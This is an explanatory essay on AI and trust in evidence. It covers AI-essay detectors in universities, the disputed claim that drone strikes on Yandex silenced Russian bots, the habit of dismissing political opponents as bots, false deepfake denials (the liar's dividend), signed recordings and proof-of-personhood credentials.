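Universities have good reason to look for AI. More than half the applicants to the policy programme submitted at least one AI-written essay after signing a statement that they had not used AI. In a survey of college professors cited by Newsday, 73% said they had dealt with integrity problems involving AI. Students who do their own work lose out if others get equal marks for work written by a chatbot. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually difficult to be sure a person has used AI, but that letting students earn perfect grades with it would be "very counterproductive".

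Teachers would still suspect students of using AI if institutions abandoned detectors. The admissions officers suspected about a third of the human essays, while GPTZero with a strict threshold wrongly flagged well under 1%. A careful institution could use a good detector to protect honest students from a teacher's hunch.

Detectors are weaker against people who try to evade them. In Epoch AI's tests, all three products missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, but they missed much more when the model had samples of an author's writing to imitate. A student may therefore avoid detection by giving a chatbot some old essays. Detectors can still wrongly flag an honest student who has an unusual style.

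Turnitin says that its product should not be a teacher's only tool. A university could treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student about the essay, and punish nobody on the score alone. If a detector wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 honest students and the conversation cleared nine of them, one would still be wrongly found to have used AI. The teacher would also have to judge the conversation independently of the score. A teacher who has just seen a score of 100% may take an ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt, much as viewers of the Café Prague video took a human caller's pauses as signs of a machine.

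Other teachers change the assignment for the whole class, which leaves them less AI use to detect and avoids accusing any particular student. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that some professors now have students write in class with pencil and paper. He also described oral exams in which an AI tool asks follow-up questions, and said these make it nearly impossible for students to have AI produce the answers.

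These alternatives also have drawbacks. A timed essay can't test whether a student can research and revise a long argument. Redesigned courses take more work to prepare and mark, and many American adjunct teachers earn only about $2,000 per class. Newby has language and auditory processing disorders and spends hours refining his writing with tutors. An oral exam or a one-hour handwritten exam might protect him from a false accusation but give him a worse mark than he deserves.

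The Rotterdam programme allows AI if students list their prompts and say what they used, so that teachers can still judge the student's own contribution. This lets students be honest about using AI, but they have to trust that markers won't lower their grades for what they disclose. The experiments with labelled emails and reviews suggest that some markers would.

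## Political opponents dismissed as bots

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a technology company often called Russia's Google. Payments, ride-hailing and cloud computing broke down for many of its customers. Within days, a story spread on social media that the strikes had also silenced Russia's propaganda bots. Users said accounts supporting Germany's far-right AfD, the populist Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had suddenly gone quiet.

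AfD won about a fifth of the vote in Germany's 2025 election, so it has millions of real supporters, many of whom presumably use social media. Anyone who believed that a fire in a Russian data centre could silence AfD's side of the online argument was assuming that few of those supporters were taking part.

### A chart of web traffic

The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter their traffic. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to roughly 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart was genuine, but many people misread the word "bot" in it. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic from Russian Federation* explains that these charts count HTTP requests, which browsers and other programs send to ask for web pages. Yandex's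 search engine constantly requests pages to index them, and most of those requests stopped when its data centres stopped working.

Holnburger points out in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (2026) that the chart covered "verified bots", whose operators Cloudflare has identified. An account that poses as an ordinary German voter would not be among them. Cloudflare can't easily measure such accounts, because they imitate people and it sees only the traffic of sites that use its services. Cloudflare reported in *Yandex outage* (2026) that search crawling had stopped, while malicious bots had moved to other networks. Most of these malicious bots were probably not propaganda accounts either, since the term also covers programs that overload websites or try stolen passwords.

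A second chart appeared to show online activity around AfD collapsing after the strikes. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it and wrote, "if confirmed, this is telling". A Czech news site then reported that the chart had no source, and Zdechovský said he should have checked it more thoroughly, according to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a web page that tracked the claim.

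On 12 October Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told a security conference in Warsaw that "it suddenly became a little easier to breathe on many social media platforms". He said there were fewer bots and that it was clear where they had come from. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*.

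### What happened to suspected propaganda accounts

Researchers who follow such accounts mostly saw nothing unusual. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that the networks tracked by the Ukrainian monitoring company LetsData behaved as they did in other weeks. A Spanish fact-check by Maldita.es, *Preguntas y respuestas de la caída de los servidores Yandex* (2026), reports that several other specialists also found no unusual fall in the accounts they monitored.

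The best evidence on the other side came on 15 October from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body. Its analysts examined 5,201 Facebook and Telegram accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, which fake accounts run by people can also show. Luis A. (2026) gives the daily figures in *Los bots rusos caen un 84 % tras ataques a Yandex*. The figure for 6 October is the week's total of 22,664 posts minus the figures for the other days.

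| Date | Strike | Posts by the suspect accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | – | 3,741 |
| 7 October | – | 4,032 |
| 8 October | Sasovo, halted | 660 |
| 9 October | Kaluga, partly damaged | 2,231 |
| 10 October | – | 4,585 |
| 11 October | Vladimir, halted | 4,711 |
| 12 October | – | 2,704 |

On the day of the first strike, posts fell by 84% and the number of active accounts by 83%. The timing doesn't fit the viral story well, though. The claim that the bots had vanished began to spread widely on 11 October, when the Cloudflare chart dropped almost to zero, but the suspect accounts posted more that day than on any other day of the week. The 43% fall on 12 October fits better, although the accounts still posted four times as much as on the 8th.

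Another Ukrainian group, CAT-UA, found that on both 8 and 11 October pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics it tracked (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). This matches the other analysis for 8 October but not for 11 October. The two groups may have followed different accounts.

A brief disruption to some accounts on 8 October is plausible. But the Center's figures cover only one week, including just two days before the first strike, which is too short to show how much the accounts' activity normally varies. A gap in data collection that day would also look much like a real fall in activity. Nobody has shown that the accounts ran on Yandex's systems, and the Center belongs to a government whose president had already announced the result.

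The Center had chosen accounts that posted on 26 topics in Ukrainian public debate. Even if their one-day fall in activity was real, it would be little evidence about AfD, Reform UK or MAGA, and it could not show that an angry stranger in a German or American argument was a bot.

On 12 October, America 2.0 listed evidence that would make the story more credible, including a report from a social media platform, proof that a known propaganda operation used Yandex's computers, and counts of posts before and after the strikes, checked against ordinary weekly changes. The Center later provided counts, but they covered only one week, so they could not be checked against ordinary weekly changes.

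### Why the story was believable

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, describes the public reaction in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026). People reported a "vibe shift", with fewer hostile replies and suspicious accounts. DiResta notes that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's impressions of social media, with little measurement of what had changed.

Such feelings are poor evidence, because many of these users had presumably already heard that the bots were gone. Someone who expects a quieter feed may notice the lack of insults and forget that other days were quiet too. People who noticed no difference also had less reason to post about it. The comments on the Café Prague video had the same problem.

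Experts quoted in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026) said people had begun to "see what they wanted to see" in the data. Holnburger also blames wishful thinking, along with confusion between different kinds of bot. The story may have been especially attractive because it suggested some of the most unpleasant opinions online had no people behind them. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have surveyed the people who shared the story.

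It was also hard to disprove quickly. DiResta writes that researchers' access to platform data is shrinking. EU law gives them some rights to it, but Holnburger says that the procedures are slow and that platforms often refuse. Outsiders can follow accounts they already know about, as LetsData does, but they can't readily tell what share of the accounts in a political argument are automated. A user who feels surrounded by bots therefore rarely sees a figure that would correct the impression.

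### How "bot" became an insult

People had been calling their opponents bots for years before the Yandex strikes. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) studied these accusations on Twitter from 2007 to 2022 in *You are a Bot!*. They collected 22.3 million English replies containing the word "bot", excluding those where it appeared only in a username. Many were not accusations, since people also write things like "I am a bot". Two annotators labelled 2,000 random replies, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to recognise accusations. The model scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy and classified about 9.1 million replies as accusations.

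The number of accusations rose steeply around 2017, after the American presidential election drew attention to bots. Accusations made up an average of 17% of each year's replies containing the word "bot" before 2017, and 46% from 2017 on.

The meaning of "bot" also changed. For each period, the researchers trained a program to find words that accusers used much like "bot". Up to 2016, these included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "shill" and "Russian". The accusations also became much more abusive, while Twitter replies in general did not.

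In the early years, the accounts that people called bots often behaved mechanically. Some posted "follow me i follow you" over and over, and others belonged to companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics, including Covid vaccines, the contest between Biden and Trump, and Scottish independence.

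Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that people now use "bot" mainly to deny that an opponent is human. Their data show that accusations usually came with insults and political arguments, but not what the accusers believed. Some may have thought they were addressing software, though the insults make this less likely in many cases because there is little point in insulting a program.

The researchers compared the accusations with scores from Botometer, a program that checked Twitter accounts for signs of automation. They scored 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused with a phrase such as "you're a bot". Most scores were clearly high or clearly low, and more were low. A low score suggests that a human runs the account. Accounts accused before 2017 had much higher scores than those accused later.

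The number of people who accused an account of being a bot was only weakly related to its bot score. The correlation was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 from 2017 onward, where zero would mean no relationship. One account attracted 1,321 accusations from 983 people, which may show only that many people read and disliked its posts.

Botometer makes mistakes too, so these scores can't show exactly how many of the accused were human. The sample also lacks accounts that disappeared before the researchers collected it, and because Twitter removed many bots, it probably overrepresents humans. This is unlikely to explain the drop in scores, because Twitter had the most time to remove bots accused before 2017, yet the remaining accounts from that period scored higher than those accused later.

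In most of the 2,670 pairs of American users whose politics the researchers could estimate from the accounts they followed, a left-leaning user accused a right-leaning one of being a bot. People on the left also accused each other fairly often, while people on the right rarely did. News about Russian accounts that supported Trump in 2016 may have led the left to expect bots on the right, and there may in fact have been more bots on the right. The pairs include only people who stated their location, and all the data come from English-language Twitter before chatbots were widely used.

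Assenmacher and colleagues describe a smaller study with similar findings, in which Halperin examined 525 comments mentioning bots under Israeli politicians' Facebook posts before the 2019 election. Partisans no longer used the word in its technical sense, but to belittle right-wing people.

### Partisan mistakes about who is a bot

Bot accusations on Twitter come only from people who chose to make them. Experiments can show whether people in general make partisan mistakes about who is a bot, because every participant judges a set of profiles and the researchers know which ones are bots.

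*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), by Lüders and colleagues, covers a survey and an experiment with American participants. The 452 Twitter users surveyed tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents rather than see bots as a threat to everyone. In the experiment, 619 people tried to tell human profiles from bot profiles, and their political leanings explained some of their errors. Confusing profiles alone should cause errors equally on both sides, so this pattern suggests that people judged the profiles partly by their politics.

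Participants also said they wanted to avoid interacting with bots. Partisan errors make this harder, because people may shun real opponents they mistake for bots and welcome bots that agree with them. Lüders and colleagues measured these intentions but did not follow participants' behaviour on Twitter.

Other evidence suggests that the bias has limits. Assenmacher and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, who expected people to be more likely to judge an account to be a bot if it expressed opposing views. Their main group of participants did not do this, but more experienced Twitter users did. Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that experienced users might have learned to use "bot" as an insult. If so, some of them called a profile a bot to express dislike, and might have answered differently with money at stake. Four more studies, published in 2023 with a total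 of 1,986 participants, examined the same tendency under the name "political bot bias".

Seeing bots also seems to make people think bots are more common. In *Exposure to Social Bots Amplifies Perceptual Biases and Regulation Propensity* (2023), Yan and colleagues asked people about bots before and after showing them some. Participants at first overestimated the number of bots and believed that bots influenced other people more easily than themselves. Both tendencies grew after exposure. Participants also became less confident that they could recognise a bot and more supportive of strict regulation.

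Researchers add the bots in such an experiment, so their presence doesn't show how common bots are on a real platform. News reports may have a similar effect. A story about a network of 5,000 fake accounts gives readers a vivid example without telling them what share of the debate came from those accounts.

Whether people overestimate the number of bots is slightly uncertain, because nobody outside the platforms knows the true number and definitions of a bot vary. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, he disputed the company's estimate and tried to use the disagreement to get out of the deal. The increase in estimates after exposure is more solid evidence than the original overestimate, because it doesn't depend on knowing the true number.

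### What the accusation costs

A person who calls an opponent a bot no longer has to answer them. If a nurse writes that a new rule has made her ward less safe, a critic can dispute her facts or propose a better rule. If the critic calls her a bot instead, other readers may also ignore what she said.

Denying being a bot doesn't help much. Assenmacher and colleagues found a large group of tweets in which people accused each other of being bots. One user would announce that the other was a bot and had been blocked, and the other would deny it and say the accuser was one. In the early years, repeating "i'm a human" was one of the things that got people accused. Reassurance often worked on the Indian helpline, but those clients wanted help and had a reason to believe the counsellor, while someone losing a political argument may prefer not to be convinced.

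If many people suspect their opponents of being bots, real public opinion can look manufactured. Suppose a debate is evenly split, with 1,000 accounts on each side, 50 of them bots. A partisan suspects 60% of the bots and 30% of the people on the other side, but only 30% of the bots and 10% of the people on their own. At these invented rates, the partisan would suspect 315 opposing accounts, 285 of them run by people, but only 110 accounts on their own side.

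| | Other side | Own side |
|---|---|---|
| Bots suspected | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| People suspected | 285 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of accounts that seem to be bots | 31.5% | 11% |
| Accounts that seem genuine | 685 | 890 |

To this partisan, nearly a third of the opposition seems fake, six times the true share. The debate is evenly split, but 57% of the accounts that seem genuine are on the partisan's own side. An opponent with the same bias would see a 57% majority for the opponent's side. Both could then be surprised by an election result, or take it as evidence of fraud.

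Political leaders can also conclude that their critics are bots. A minister who receives 10,000 angry messages about a pension cut may find it convenient to blame a foreign campaign, much as some politicians call real recordings fake. The pensioners who wrote then have to prove that they are real people before anyone discusses the cut.

These harms are mostly inferred. Assenmacher and colleagues didn't measure how accusations affected the people accused, and they call for research on this and on the dismissal of human opinions as "bot chatter". To measure the effect on debate, researchers could have people discuss a policy in small, all-human groups and tell randomly chosen groups that a bot might be present. They could then compare how often participants answered each other's arguments and whether they changed their minds. The experiment would also show whether the mere possibility of bots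 makes people trust their opponents less, which the accusation data can't show because nearly every tweet in it is about a particular suspect.

### Covert campaigns and single accounts

Covert political campaigns do exist, so people have reason to worry about them. In October 2026, LetsData was following a Russia-linked network that had earlier spread fake websites imitating the German newspaper *Die Welt*. According to Vivdych's report on the company, the network was now promoting a fake site of Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency, with material about mobilisation for the war. A reader who trusted the agency's name could easily have taken it for real news.

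LetsData's analysts could see a network of accounts over time and connect its earlier fake sites with its new one. An ordinary user who reads a single hostile reply from a stranger has only its wording, the profile and perhaps some older posts. The opinion in the reply is particularly weak evidence, because a propaganda campaign tries to choose opinions that many real people already hold.

The word "bot" also obscures what is wrong with such a campaign, which is that it deceives readers. A paid worker who runs 20 false identities by hand misleads readers just as software would, so checking only for software would miss much of the danger, as it would with romance scams. Some bots deceive nobody, such as an openly automated account that posts train delays.

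How cautious a reader should be depends on what they want to learn from a post. A reader can judge an argument about whether a tax is fair on its merits, whoever wrote it. The reliability of an eyewitness account, such as a soldier's description of an attack, depends on the witness, so a reader has good reason to look for other evidence before believing it. Even without bots, many similar posts are weak evidence of public opinion, because people who post about politics aren't a random sample of voters. A properly conducted survey is a better guide.

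Users can be cautious without deciding whether a particular account is human. They can decline to share an unsourced story, ignore an abusive reply or report an account that posts the same link hundreds of times. These steps do little harm if the account turns out to belong to a real person. Publicly calling that person a bot is a much stronger step, usually taken on much weaker evidence. Where bots are a small minority, most of the accounts an ordinary user suspects will belong to humans, and partisan bias makes political opponents more likely to be wrongly suspected.

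Someone who answers a bot by mistake in a political argument usually loses only a few minutes. Other readers may benefit from a good answer even if a bot prompted it. A reply can bring a bad post more attention, so it is sometimes better to say nothing, but people can do that without accusing anyone of being a bot.

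## Denying real evidence by calling it AI-made

When a genuine recording shows a politician doing wrong, the politician can say it is an AI-made deepfake, which is a realistic but fabricated image, video or audio recording of a real person. If enough people believe this, or just become unsure, the politician keeps supporters who would otherwise have left. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) called this benefit the liar's dividend.

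The dividend depends on several things happening in order. First, people learn that software can fake a face or a voice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two cases, one involving videos from India's 2024 election campaign in which two film actors falsely appeared to endorse a party, and the other a $6 million fine that American regulators imposed on a consultant over calls with an AI-cloned voice. Then a real recording appears, and the person in it calls it fake. Most of the audience can't check, so some people give the denial a little weight.

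Chesney and Citron, both law professors, predicted that the liar's dividend would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because warning people that recordings can be fake also gives them reason to doubt real ones. In October 2026 the forensics expert Hany Farid estimated that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). That estimate covers popular content in general, so it doesn't give the odds that a particular damaging clip is fake. A clip that reporters have traced to its source is much more likely to be real.

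People who call an opponent a bot exploit the same uncertainty, but they discredit a speaker, while the liar's dividend comes from discrediting evidence. An argument can be sound no matter who posted it, but a recording of a minister taking a bribe proves nothing unless it is authentic. The person who calls the recording fake also usually knows whether it is, whereas someone who calls a stranger a bot is guessing. If others believe the lie, it hurts whoever needed a recording as proof, such as an employee who taped a manager's threats.

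### Experiments with real scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) was the first study to test by experiment whether such lies benefit the people who tell them. Its five experiments, run in 2021 and 2022, involved 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which a former politician made an offensive remark, usually about race, gender or identity. The four politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin, according to *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*.

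Participants then saw a response the researchers had invented. In one version, the politician claimed misinformation and stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for the alleged misinformation. A control group saw no response. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

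The table shows how much each denial raised that score compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' answers varied. Political psychologists call a gain of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Experiment | Denial | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Stressed uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear gain |
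| February 2021 | Blamed opponents | 0.15 | No clear gain |
| November 2022 | Stressed uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear gain |
| November 2022 | Blamed opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. The denials helped even among supporters of the other party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one.

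The gains in the text column are little evidence about AI, however, because participants who read a transcript saw the politician call the story false and misleading. Only those who watched the video saw the politician call it a deepfake. As Schiff and colleagues acknowledge, the two columns therefore differ in both the wording of the denial and the kind of evidence. Their results are good evidence that dismissing a story as fake news helps a politician, but claiming a deepfake helped in only one of four comparisons.

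That one gain came in the later experiment, and similar gains may follow. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey company. In that experiment, 96% of participants passed both attention checks, compared with about 40% in the others.

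It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, which used only text, 44% of the control group agreed that the politician "really said" the offensive words, compared with 35% to 36% in the groups that read a denial. Earlier experiments asked a vaguer question and found no change. Some participants may have believed the scandal and still liked a politician who fought back.

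None of the denials lowered participants' trust in the media compared with silence. This is some evidence against spillover distrust, since a single lie about one story didn't make people doubt news in general. But only 23% to 33% of the control groups trusted the media to begin with, and no one in these experiments heard politicians call stories fake repeatedly over many weeks.

### A German test of deepfake claims

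False deepfake claims did better against video in an early 2024 experiment in Germany, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026). The 182 participants, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and were told to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

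| Average rating out of 7 | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seemed manipulated, politician A | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seemed manipulated, politician B | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gaps in leadership ratings are large, but the experiment can't show how much of each gap came from the lie helping and how much came from the apology hurting the politician by confirming that they were drunk. It had no comparison case in which the politician stayed silent. Belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the overall difference. The typical viewer of politician B was undecided about the video (a rating of 4) even after hearing the claim that it was fake.

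The German result therefore doesn't contradict the American ones, which compared deepfake claims with silence. The results may also differ because the German participants were unlikely to know the footage, while half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers. Grohmann and colleagues think this familiarity made the videos harder to deny. Both teams finished before the video generators of 2025 and 2026 appeared, and people who have seen those generators at work may find a deepfake claim more plausible than these participants did.

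### From Khartoum to Paris

In the summer of 2023, a recording spread in Sudan of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men making embarrassing remarks about the country's 2018 revolution and its leading politicians. On 16 July, Ardol posted a statement on behalf of himself and one of the others saying that the recording was made with AI. He argued that their rivals had used publicly available samples of their voices. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that investigations later showed the recording was authentic.

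The denial seems to have failed. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% believed him. About a third of the reasons distrustful commenters gave were technical. These commenters thought AI could not produce several people talking over each other, with inside jokes and local slang. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as the software improves. Another 16% of the reasons concerned Ardol's reputation, which would have counted against him just as much if the recording had been fake.

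Replies to a recording that really was AI-generated were similar. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted the recording, in which Sudan's army chief apparently discussed an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust, but only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI. Most of the reasons concerned the presenter, the facts in his caption or the commenter's support for the army. Some commenters accepted the recording and objected only to the presenter's account of it. The replies suggest that commenters judged mainly by whom they already trusted. However, the people who wrote or liked them are not a sample of the Sudanese public, so the percentages can't show how many people believed either man.

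Doubt can also spread when the person in the video wants people to believe it. So many AI-generated videos circulated during the Iran war of 2026 that people thought a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was also fake, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*. The article cites a New York Times report of 17 March about a "proof of life" video that, according to the headline, Netanyahu had posted. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*, also lists Netanyahu's video among the real ones that people dismissed. The mistake led people to doubt that he was alive, which helped nobody in the video. Posting another video is weak proof to someone who already thinks the videos are fake. A prime minister can also appear in public or meet foreign visitors, but a missing soldier whose family has received a video can't.

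Reporters can investigate a claim that a particular video is fake, as they did in Sudan, but they have nothing to examine when a leader doesn't name one. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that rioting broke out in France on 17 October 2026, and that four days later President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images and false accounts of it. He didn't say which images he meant, which leaves listeners free to apply the accusation to any real footage they dislike. Some of the images may well have been fake, so this isn't a known case of the liar's dividend.

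Lawyers have also tried this argument in court. *Liar's dividend* notes that the defence of Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors accused of taking a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, suggested that AI might have generated evidence against him. A jury convicted him anyway. Elon Musk's lawyers made a similar suggestion about recordings of his public claims about Tesla's self-driving software, according to OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics*. Courts can deal with such claims better than voters can, because they can question the speaker under oath and ask for the original file.

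Someone can also admit that a document is real but blame AI for what is in it, as the Dutch student in Groningen did with the errors in his reference list. If he hadn't had an earlier draft to show, his explanation would have sounded just like a cheat's excuse. Proving that the document is genuine doesn't settle such a dispute, because the two sides disagree about who is responsible for its contents.

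### Denials before deepfakes

Public figures called real evidence fake long before AI could plausibly have made it. In 2017, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his insults about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photographs of police violence in Catalonia. If such denials worked as well then as they do now, AI has done little to make them more effective.

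Schiff and colleagues' third experiment partly supports this objection. In it, 2,996 people read about a scandal, followed by a claim of misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. The claim of misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore be hardly more useful than a plain denial. Plain denials may themselves work better now than they used to, but the experiment had no earlier data for comparison.

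The gain may also be easy to reverse. In the second experiment, a claim of misinformation raised support by 0.08, but the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. Outside an experiment, a fact-check usually arrives later than the claim and reaches fewer people.

Even a denial that people believe may not undo the damage. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants judged whether a person was guilty after watching a deepfake about them. Most relied on the video despite a warning that it was fake, and so did participants who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task might explain some of this. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos but didn't repair the politicians'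 reputations. Most of the harm had faded within a week, though. Both studies used fake videos with true warnings. If real videos with false denials have the same effect, a liar could persuade viewers that a real video is fake and still lose their goodwill.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that calling evidence a deepfake will end every scandal. The objection is weaker for video, though, because deepfakes have given people an excuse they didn't have before. Grohmann and colleagues chose an apology for comparison because, before deepfakes, a politician on film had little chance of denying that the event took place. Even if a false denial convinces few people, it can leave the politician better off than having no denial available.

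False denials also harm people who really have been faked. Suppose everyone shown in a damaging fake recording says it is fake, and some people shown in damaging real recordings say the same about theirs.

| Fakes among the 100 | Chance a denial is true if 20% of the guilty deny | If 60% of the guilty deny |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 56% | 29% |

Suppose five of 100 accused people are victims of fakes, and all five say so. If 20% of the 95 guilty people also claim the evidence is fake, there are 19 false denials alongside the five honest ones. If 60% do, there are 57. The more often guilty people use this excuse, the less reason others have to believe a victim who says the same thing. More fakes would have the opposite effect, because they make every denial more plausible, including the false ones.

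### Signed recordings

A camera can help settle these disputes by signing what it records. It computes a short code from the file and signs the code with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so the file carries a history of what happened to it, called a provenance record.

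If the keys are secure, a valid record proves that a particular device produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, except in the ways it lists. With a trustworthy clock, it can also prove when the file was made. A reliable date would have answered part of Dastis's complaint, since he said the fake photographs dated back to 2012. But the camera will also sign a staged scene, or a deepfake playing on a screen in front of it. The record can't show that a caption is accurate, and Mohamed notes that most disinformation in Sudan was text or real material taken out of context.

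AI-made material isn't necessarily false. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that visible AI labels encourage people to assume it is, although a synthetic image may be an accurate diagram. The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with an exception for evidently artistic or satirical work. Forgers won't comply, so the lack of a label doesn't show that a recording is real.

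The lack of a provenance record does not show that a recording is fake, either. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recordings are real, and only real ones have records. If 10% of the real ones have them, 810 of the 910 recordings without records are real, or 89%, which is almost the same as the 90% for all recordings. If 90% of the real ones have them, only 90 of the 190 without records are real, or 47%. A missing record would then be a good reason to look harder, but rejecting every recording without one would still mean rejecting 90 real ones.

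Those 90 would probably include many of the most important. People who film a beating or tape a corrupt official often use whatever phone they have. A copy that has passed through several messaging apps may have lost its record, and a whistleblower may delete the record on purpose, because a record that identifies the device can also identify its owner. The people with the most to hide could then dismiss a real recording with a new excuse, that an honest one would have been signed.

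In 2019 Chesney and Citron expected provenance systems to be of limited use until one became common enough for the large platforms to require it. They also foresaw a service that would record the whole lives of people who fear being faked, so that they could prove where they had been and what they had said. They warned that this would destroy much of the customer's privacy and also record everyone the customer met. If many public figures bought such a service, one who refused could find it harder to deny a deepfake.

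## Proof-of-personhood systems

The cryptography used to check recordings can also help people prove that they are human. A proof-of-personhood system lets someone show a website that they are a real person, and usually that they have no other account there, ideally without revealing who they are. A call-centre worker with such a proof wouldn't need to cough or giggle to convince a caller that they are human. But as more people get this proof, those without it look more suspicious.

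### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed proposal from a group that included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace where the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites compare records. The design relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

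Adler and colleagues leave the details open. One version would work as follows for Maria, who wants to join a forum that allows one account per person.

1. Maria shows an issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has already used it to get a credential, then records the passport number as used, but not which credential she received.
2. Her phone creates a linked pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays on the phone. The issuer lets her add the public key to its list of valid keys, without noting whose it is.
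3. When Maria joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that she has the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
4. The phone also sends a code, called a nullifier, that the forum can use to recognise her if she tries to open a second account.
5. After a set period the credential expires and Maria has to renew it, which limits how long a thief could use it.

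If *k* is Maria's private key and *s* is the name of the service, the nullifier is

*n* = *H*(*k*, *s*),

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and service always give the same code, so the forum can count Maria's accounts. A dating app has a different name and receives an unrelated code, so the two companies can't use the codes to find out that they have the same customer.

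The proof hides Maria only among the other people on the list, so a list of ten names would protect her very little. Websites may also recognise her by other details, such as her browser or an email address she uses elsewhere.

Privacy also makes it harder to replace a lost credential. If Maria loses her phone and the issuer never recorded which key was hers, the issuer can't tell which one to cancel. If it gives her a new credential anyway, she could have two. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry periods, and they favour several issuers so that someone who loses one credential can turn to another. But if a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts.

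### Irises, documents and acquaintances

The issuer has to check that an applicant is a real person and hasn't enrolled before. The main options are to measure the applicant's body, inspect official documents or ask other people.

World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, uses a spherical camera called the Orb to photograph an applicant's face and irises and confirm that they are a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. Torpey points out that the company sells a way to prove that someone isn't fake, while OpenAI's video software makes convincing fakes easier to produce.

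Nearly everyone has some body feature that a scanner can measure, so biometric systems can include people who have no papers. But the check for duplicates becomes harder as the system grows, because each newcomer must differ from everyone already enrolled. If a single comparison wrongly matches two different people with probability *m*, and *N* people have enrolled, a newcomer's chance of at least one false match is about

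1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*.

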